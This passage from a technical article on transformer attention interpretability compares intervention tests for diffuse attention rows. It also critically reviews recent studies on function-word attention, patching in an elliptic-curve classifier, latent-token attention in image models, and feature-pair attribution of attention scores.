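Changing one past token is usually less disruptive. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained tiny transformers on groups of three tokens, one representing a cause and two representing its effects. Once the cause is known, one effect provides no further information about the other, and the models' predictions reflected this. Changing the cause shifted their predictions for an effect by 0.56, close to the correct average of 0.60, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. Changing the other effect made no difference beyond the models' ordinary error.

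As with deleting a word, the effect comes through every route in the model, so a large effect doesn't show that a particular head attended to the token, and a small one doesn't show that no head did.

### What four explanations predict

A diffuse row could come from a head that averages all past tokens regardless of order, a filter that weights tokens by lag, or a head that finds many matching tokens. It could also come from an idle head if the sink has been removed from the map. The table gives the expected effects through that head alone, assuming that the model uses whatever the head writes, the values don't contain position information, and both texts have the same length.

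| Test | Order-free average | Lag-specific filter | Content matching | Idle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Almost no change |
| Block one edge | Small effect, regardless of lag | Effect depends on lag | Effect depends on the match | Almost no change, unless the edge leads to the sink |
| Make all weights equal | No change | Output changes | Output changes | Output may change because weight leaves the sink |
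| Fix weights at their average, vary the values | Still averages the new values | Still filters the new values | Stops following matches | Almost no change |
| Use weights from another text | No change | No change | Attention goes to the other text's matches | Almost no change |
| Shuffle past tokens | Same output | Weights stay in place, so output changes | Weights follow tokens, so output stays the same | Almost no change |
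| Change one past token | Same effect at every lag | Effect depends on lag | Effect depends on the match, and other weights may change | Almost no change |

As an invented example, suppose the values are again 10, 20, 30 and 40, latest first. The averaging head gives each token a weight of 0.25. The lag filter uses 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from latest to oldest. The matching head gives more weight to lower values, from 0.4 for the lowest to 0.1 for the highest, so its row is identical to the lag filter's on this text. The idle head gives each token 0.01 and puts the other 0.96 on a start token with a value of zero, which only this head can attend to.

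| Test | Average | Lag filter | Matching | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Weights taken from the reversed text | 25 | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| Past tokens reversed | 25 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Latest value raised to 100 | 47.5 | 56 | 35 | 1.9 |

Setting the attention weights equal distinguishes the averaging head from the lag filter and the matching head, but it changes the idle head's output the most. Reversing the tokens then distinguishes the lag filter from the matching head, which inspecting the original attention row could not do.

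For a diffuse row, replacing the weights is the best first test because it directly shows whether the small differences between them matter. Shuffling can then show whether those differences depend on position or content. Removing the head is useful mainly for ruling out that it has no effect. Changing or blocking a single token is a weak test in a long text, so changing all the tokens in a range of lags is better.

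### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention weights directly in several small language models. They first measured the average weight at each lag across all heads and layers.

| Lag | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
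| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0061 | 0.0070 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 80 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0021 |
| 95 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0403 | 0.0291 |

Attention falls steeply up to a lag of about 50 tokens, then levels off. These profiles combine every head in the model, so they can't be used to identify a particular computation, unlike the decay rates that theory predicts for a head tracking a hidden state.

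The jump at lag 100 is an artefact of how Dangal and Shakya sampled positions. Some of the tokens 100 steps back were the first token in the text, which is an attention sink. If the sink held half the weight, only 8 percent of the sampled pairs would need to include it to produce the Llama figure. Dangal and Shakya excluded this lag from their analysis.

They then added a constant to the scores of all function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head and layer. With the largest constant, 2, attention to these words rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The effects on the models' use of earlier text were mostly null. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at lags of 10 to 30, but got 0.3 points worse at lags of 40 to 90. Llama-3.2-3B got up to 5 points worse, though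 this result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. Their experiment does not establish this, because it changed every head at once, so improvements in some heads could have cancelled damage in others. They also checked the increase in attention only at lag 5, while many of the null results are at longer lags.

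The increase is also oddly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by 7.4 relative to tokens whose scores stay the same, so an increase of only 16 to 24 percent would imply that function words already held about 80 percent of the attention in the rows that dominate the average.

In a separate retrieval test, the models read four similar facts and had to rank the right name above the other three. At a lag of 80, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 percent of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. The attention profiles predict this ranking, because attention decays more slowly in OPT-1.3B, although Dangal and Shakya describe the result as the opposite of what the profiles predict. Their view has better support at lag 10, where attention was much higher but both models succeeded in only about 36 percent of trials. The comparison between lags is still imperfect, because the spacing between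 the facts changed with the lag.

They also replaced every preposition in the last 60 tokens with a line break, which lowered OPT-1.3B's probability for the target word by 0.095. Replacing the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.068. Within the last 5 tokens, replacing content words had the larger effect (0.126, against 0.064 for prepositions). This suggests that OPT-1.3B makes particular use of prepositions over longer distances, though repeat runs sometimes gave effects that differed by a factor of two.

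### An important input with almost no attention

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. Elliptic curves are a type of cubic equation studied in number theory, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. The models received 128 numbers per curve and were about 99 percent accurate.

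Konda chose one representative model and patched one position at a time, replacing its vector in a rank-1 curve with the vector from a rank-0 curve. The patching effect is the fraction of the difference between the two outputs that the patch restored, averaged over 200 pairs of curves.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | Under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
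| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | Under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received less than 1 percent of the attention. Position 11 had little effect, even though it received the most attention of those listed. But these weights come from one of the four heads in the first layer, so another head could have attended to position 31. The patching effect also depends on how the values differ between the two curves.

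Some of the mismatch may be noise. The classical formula that the model appears to approximate gives positions 11 and 13 almost the same importance, yet their measured effects differ by more than a factor of three.

The single-position effects are all small, and the ten largest add up to only 20 percent of the difference. We'd expect this if the model combines weak evidence from many inputs. Ranking these effects then doesn't reliably show how much the model depends on the inputs together.

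### Concentration or location?

Some image models insert vectors called latent tokens into their reasoning in place of words. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several of these models attend to the image more narrowly while producing latent tokens than while answering. To test whether this attention pattern helps, they removed the latent tokens and selected the questions that the model had answered correctly but now got wrong.

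They then changed how attention at the answer was distributed over the image, keeping the total weight on the image fixed. One condition copied the distribution from the latent tokens, and another used an equally concentrated distribution at random locations. The table shows how many of the lost answers each condition recovered in three models.

| Attention to the image | MVH-SFT | MVH-RL | ILVR-Stage1 |
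|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanted from latent tokens | 47% | 39% | 36% |
| Equally concentrated, random locations | 42% | 33% | 33% |
| On the relevant part of the image | 60% | 56% | 49% |
| Number of questions | 45 | 18 | 78 |

The transplanted attention did only 3 to 6 points better than the random control, and the confidence intervals for all three differences include zero. With so few questions, a modest benefit is still possible. Without the control, recovering 47 percent of the answers would have looked like strong evidence that the locations the model attended to mattered.

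Concentration may not have helped either. The model had first answered every selected question wrong, so any disturbance that made it choose again would correct some answers by luck. With four options, a random guess is right 25 percent of the time. Spreading the same total weight evenly over the image would test this.

The same kind of control would help with diffuse attention. If transplanting a diffuse row improves a prediction, substituting a random row with the same entropy can show whether the improvement depends on the particular positions or whether any broad average would do.

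### Explaining scores with pairs of features

Changing a weight can show that it matters, but not why the head assigned it. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic address this by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a residual stream vector as a sum of a small number of active features. The score multiplies a vector at the query position by a vector at the key position, so it expands into

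score = sum over i and k of a(i) b(k) M(i, k) + remainder

Here a(i) is the strength of feature i at the query position, b(k) is the strength of feature k at the key position, and M(i, k) measures how strongly the head's QK circuit matches the two features. The remainder contains terms from biases and from what the autoencoder doesn't capture.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Mary Sue" and later has to complete "Aunt Mary". At least two separate feature matches lead heads to attend to "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the current position matches a feature for the word after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other, but the attention map shows only the combined result.

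In another example, the model has to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they don't. The match between yellow and banana raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the input to these heads' queries. Attention shifted as predicted, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is stronger evidence than the attribution alone, because the intervention changes the proposed cause of the attention and tests the effect on both the attention weights and the answer.

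The method could help distinguish diffuse rows that look identical. If many positions get weight because the same pair of features matches at each one, the head is matching content. If no pair's contribution varies much between positions, the head is closer to an order-free average. Only this variation affects the weights, because even a large term cancels out in the softmax if it adds the same amount, say 5, to every score in a row. With rotary encoding, the match between two features also depends on the lag, so a lag-specific filter may show up as the same pair contributing different amounts at different distances.
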